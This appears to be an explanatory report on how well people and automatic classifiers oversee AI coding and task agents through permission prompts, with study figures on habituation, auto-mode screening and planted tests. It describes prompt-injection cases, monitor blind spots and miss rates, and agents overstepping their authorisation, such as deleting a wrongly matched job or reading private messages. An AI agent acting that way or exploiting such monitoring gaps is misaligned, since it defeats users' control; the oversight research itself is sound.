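People tend to accept consent dialogs without much thought when the dialogs look familiar, according to research reviewed in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026). The paper also cites Akhawe and Felt's 2013 study of browser warnings as evidence that a warning's effectiveness depends strongly on its design. Habituation may therefore be worse with some prompts than with others.

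In the largest test with an agent, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers do coding work in a test environment. They knew they were taking part in an evaluation but not what it measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command, which would not run even if approved. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

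Habituation is only one possible explanation for this fall. Testers who got through 50 prompts may have been quicker and less careful from the start. People also learn from 50 harmless prompts that danger is rare, so part of the fall may be a prevalence effect. The testers weren't risking their own code, so they may have been less careful overall than people at work. But the command was clearly dangerous, and an account number with two swapped digits would be much harder to notice.

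### Missing what is rare

People watching for a signal are less likely to detect it the rarer it is and the longer they watch. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026), a paper about language models, calls this decline well documented in humans.

When attacks are rare, people can miss a larger share of them even if they see just as well as before. Signal detection theory separates how well someone can tell two cases apart from how much evidence they want before raising an alarm. Suppose a glance at an account number leaves the approver with a level of doubt that averages 0 for right numbers and 2 for wrong ones, with a standard deviation of 1 in both cases. If half the numbers are wrong, the approver makes the fewest mistakes by refusing whenever the doubt exceeds 1, and misses 16% of the wrong numbers. If only one number in a hundred is wrong, the threshold that minimizes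 mistakes rises to about 3.3, and the approver misses 90% of the wrong numbers.

An approver who considers a stolen payment far worse than a delayed one should refuse at a lower level of doubt. But needless delays will annoy them every week, and they may never see a theft. If the screen also shows the right number, careful reading settles the question and doubt matters less. In that case, the rarity of attacks probably causes harm by making people stop reading sooner.

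Dechand and colleagues tried different rates of attack when they piloted their fingerprint experiment. They found that participants who faced frequent attacks were more alert and caught far more of them. They give no figures for the difference.

### Why laboratory results flatter a format

Wrong items are much more common in most comparison experiments than at work. Half the pairs differed in Hsiao and colleagues' experiment, 40% in the York experiment and 14% in Dechand's. The accountants in Tan and colleagues' experiment faced one attack in 30 checks, which is closer to ordinary work but still frequent. If the firm's approver answers 40 prompts a day for 250 working days a year, and one prompt a year is wrong, the rate is one in 10,000.

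The participants also knew to compare and had something to compare against, and two of the research teams excluded the people who made the most obvious mistakes. The published rates are therefore probably closer to a format's best possible performance than to its performance in an office.

Inattention also shrinks the differences between formats. Suppose people miss 10% of attacks in one format and 3% in another when they compare the codes, but they compare them only one time in five. They would catch 18% of attacks with the first format and 19.4% with the second. If the better format also takes longer to read, more people may skip the comparison, and this small advantage could disappear.

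Skipping the check is sometimes reasonable. At ten seconds each, 10,000 checks a year take about 28 hours. If they reliably stopped one wrong payment of $2,150 a year, checking would save the firm about $77 per hour of the approver's time. If a wrong payment occurred only once in ten years, it would save less than $8 per hour. The savings would be much larger for a payment of $200,000, so a firm might reasonably want more care with a few large payments than with everything else.

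### What an approval rate of 93% shows

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* says that users accept 93% of permission prompts. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* repeats the figure and adds that the more approvals people see, the less attention they pay to each. In August 2026, Anthropic put the rate at 97%. It said that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands, but that such a high rate suggests many users are approving by reflex.

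The approval rate alone isn't enough to tell whether a reviewer is paying attention. If 97% of prompts deserve approval, a perfect reviewer and one who refuses three in every hundred at random will both approve 97%. Telling them apart requires knowing which prompts each one refused.

Dangerous commands may be much rarer than 3%. When Anthropic ran its automatic reviewer on 10,000 ordinary actions from its staff's sessions, the reviewer blocked 0.4%, and Anthropic counts those blocks as mistakes. The comparison is rough because many of these actions would never have led to a prompt, but it suggests that people refuse many prompts for reasons other than danger.

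A survey of 203 developers in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) supports this. When asked why they step in while an agent is working, 65% said because it had misunderstood the task or headed in the wrong direction, while only 34% said because it was about to run a risky or destructive command.

Anthropic also points out that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual requests. This shows that users are willing to say no. But a plan contains many more choices to disagree with than a single command, so people would probably reject plans more often even if they read every command carefully.

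A high approval rate doesn't prove that oversight is working either, as *From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance* (2026) notes. The experiment with the dangerous commands is much better evidence of carelessness than any approval rate, because the researchers knew that the commands should be rejected.

### People approving an agent's actions

Hossain and colleagues tested what a prompt should show when an action looks harmless by itself. In one of their examples, a user wants an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. The agent asks to send a file called `report.csv` to the right auditor, but it has built the file from complete invoice rows. Eighty unpaid volunteers each made 12 decisions, half of them about requests that broke the user's rules. Each person saw one of four prompts.

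| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact details as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Details, user's rules and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, with the combined effect in one statement | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Stating the combined effect may have helped further, but Hossain and colleagues' estimate for that step ranges from about 20 percentage points fewer unsafe approvals to 4 points more. A participant who has just seen several bad requests has good reason to read the next one closely.

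The better prompts have drawbacks that matter more when unsafe requests are rare. If these rates held for 10,000 requests a year, one of them unsafe, the fourth prompt would raise the chance of stopping the unsafe request from 45% to 76%. It would also add about 47 hours of answering time and nearly 600 mistaken refusals. The refusal estimate is uncertain because it is based on a difference of only seven approvals out of 120.

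People without a software background did no better with everyday tasks. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 of them supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of these went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading private messages. Participants who decided on every action blocked 59.6% of these seven and took about eight seconds per decision. Not every approval was a mistake, though. Nearly nine in ten let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight, which some may have welcomed.

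Developers who review an agent's code carefully seem little more careful when approving its actions. In the survey by Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 64% of developers said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, the figure was 61%. Developers who knew of security or privacy problems with agents were more likely to approve without close review than those who didn't (70% against 43%), even after the researchers adjusted for how much each developer used agents. The developers reported their own habits, so these figures may be too high or too low.

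In the interviews and survey reported in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), how closely software practitioners watched an agent depended on how risky the task felt, how much they trusted the agent, and how much time and energy they had. A monthly payment to a familiar supplier feels very safe, which suggests that approvers could easily miss a near-duplicate of one.

### Fewer prompts

One way to keep people from tiring of prompts is to show fewer. A sandbox limits what an agent's commands can reach, so the agent can work inside it without asking. Anthropic says its sandbox for Claude Code cut permission prompts by 84%, which would reduce forty prompts in a morning to six or seven. But somebody has to configure each new capability, and anything that needs wider network access has to run outside the sandbox. Paying Alder Paper needs that access, so the approver would still see that prompt, but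 among far fewer others.

Showing people fewer prompts may not make them review each one more carefully. In Yan's experiment, one group decided on all 18 actions, seven of which went too far. In a second group, a model allowed eight actions by itself and asked people about the other ten, including all seven of these. This raised the share of prompts that people had reason to refuse from 39% to 70%, but they approved the seven actions slightly more often, 46% of the time compared with 40% in the first group.

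A third group wrote standing rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules. When prompted, they approved 67% of the actions that went too far. Overall, they blocked about 40% of such actions, the worst result of the three groups. Yan assigned some later recruits only to this group, so the comparison isn't fully random. Eighteen actions may also be too few for people to get tired of prompts. But the study offers no sign that interrupting people less makes them stricter.

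Having few decisions to make can also leave people unprepared for the important ones. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people lose track of what a system is doing when it seldom needs them, but must still be alert enough to step in at the right moment.

### Automatic screening

Auto mode in Claude Code replaces most prompts with a model that decides whether an action may run. A fast first stage flags anything suspicious, and a slower second stage rechecks what the first flagged. The model receives the user's messages and the agent's commands. Its input excludes the agent's explanations, which the agent could otherwise use to argue for approval, and the documents and web pages the agent has read, where an attacker might have planted instructions.

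Anthropic gave auto mode the same dangerous commands as its 1,053 testers, and auto mode blocked 937 of them, or 89%. It stopped 800 commands that a tester had approved, while the testers stopped only six of the 116 it missed, or about 5%. Using both would have raised the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%. An inattentive person therefore adds very little as a second check, at least with commands like these.

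Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode and may have been doing different kinds of work. Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on most individual and team plans in August 2026.

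Auto mode did somewhat worse on mistakes from real work, missing 17% of 52 cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user authorised. With so few cases, the true rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the model identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. Anthropic says auto mode shouldn't replace careful human review where the stakes are high.

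Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, agrees that screening is better than asking people to click "OK" every few steps. He objects that 11% of the dangerous commands still got through and wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's results. He worries, for example, about a software package whose instructions tell the agent to fetch files with a second, malicious package before running the tests. He would rather run agents without access to data or tools that could do harm.

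Near-duplicates are especially hard for this kind of screening. In one incident Anthropic describes, a user told an agent to "cancel my job", and the agent found the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. Auto mode should block this, because the user never named that job. But Anthropic concedes that the screening model can't tell whether the agent found a job's number in a real list or made it up.

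An account number would probably cause the same problem. If the user says "pay Alder Paper's invoice", the screening model receives that request and a payment to 6093 2174 8852, but not the invoice. It might block the payment because the user gave no account number, or it might allow it. Either way, it couldn't detect that two digits had been swapped. That would still require comparing the number with a saved entry.

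### Interrupting the approver

Another approach is to make the prompt harder to ignore. In *Are You Sure?* (2026), Li, Dai and colleagues had 303 people do realistic tasks using agents that an attacker had compromised. In one task, a hidden note in a job application made the agent favour the wrong candidate. Some participants saw a single notice about possible risks at the start, some saw a small reminder beside every answer, and some were interrupted by an alert they had to acknowledge when the agent's output was suspicious.

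Only 8.6% of participants who got the notice later reported anything unusual, compared with 20.0% for the reminder and 25.0% for the alert. Three-quarters of participants therefore reported nothing unusual even when the alert appeared at the suspicious moment. The paper gives conflicting group sizes, either about 100 people each or 183, 60 and 60. With groups of 60, the reminder and the alert differ by three people, so only their advantage over the notice means much.

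Even people who notice something unusual may not refuse it. Some participants took a warning as a sign that the system was well made, and trusted it more. Others described making only a partial check: "I only checked the first few things if they matched". Li and colleagues conclude that a warning should interrupt people and also make the check easy.

Approvers can learn to dismiss an alert that needs only one click as automatically as they approve the prompt it interrupts. Retyping the critical details, as the German bank devices require, is slower but harder to do without thinking.

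### Planted test cases

Airport X-ray machines sometimes show security staff a picture of a weapon that isn't in the bag, to see whether they are still paying attention. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) proposes a similar test for approvals, in which an organisation slips known errors into the stream of requests and counts how many the reviewers catch. It also proposes having reviewers judge replays of past near-misses, first with plenty of time and then under a normal workload. The difference in their results would indicate how much they miss because they are busy.

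Anthropic's experiment shows that such tests are practical for measurement. It showed testers a false command that had no effect if approved. Planted tests might also improve attention by making errors less rare. Planting one wrong payment in every 50 would raise the rate of wrong payments from 0.01% to about 2%, and Dechand's pilot suggests that people are better at catching errors when they see more of them. None of the agent-approval studies covered here tested this remedy.

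An experiment with programmers suggests that the benefit could be short-lived. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people each do six coding tasks with an agent. In a third of the tasks, the agent's code had a hidden defect that passed the automatic checks. In another third, the checks failed and a comment pointed to the problem. When a hidden defect came immediately after a visible failure, the programmers fixed it in 12 of 24 tasks. When one task with correct code came in between, they fixed it in only one of 11.

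Those 11 tasks came from six people, so the true size of the drop is very uncertain. Over the whole experiment, programmers who had already encountered a visible failure fixed hidden defects about as often as those who hadn't. The programmers were reviewing code rather than allowing or refusing actions, but a planted test would similarly remind an approver suddenly that things can go wrong. If the effect lasts for only one or two prompts, an organisation would need so many tests that they would become a burden.

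Asking approvers how sure they are wouldn't replace such tests. Dissanayake and colleagues found that when programmers failed to fix a hidden defect, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of cases.

Software that plants payments to test approvers has to make certain that those payments can never go through. Approvers may also come to assume that anything strange is only a test. The planted errors have to resemble the ones the firm fears, because an approver who catches every payment to an unknown company may still miss two swapped digits in Alder Paper's account number. Even an approver who catches ten planted errors out of ten could have a true miss rate as high as about 26%. To show with the usual 95% confidence that the rate is below 5%, they would have to catch 59 in a row, which would take more than a year at one test a week.
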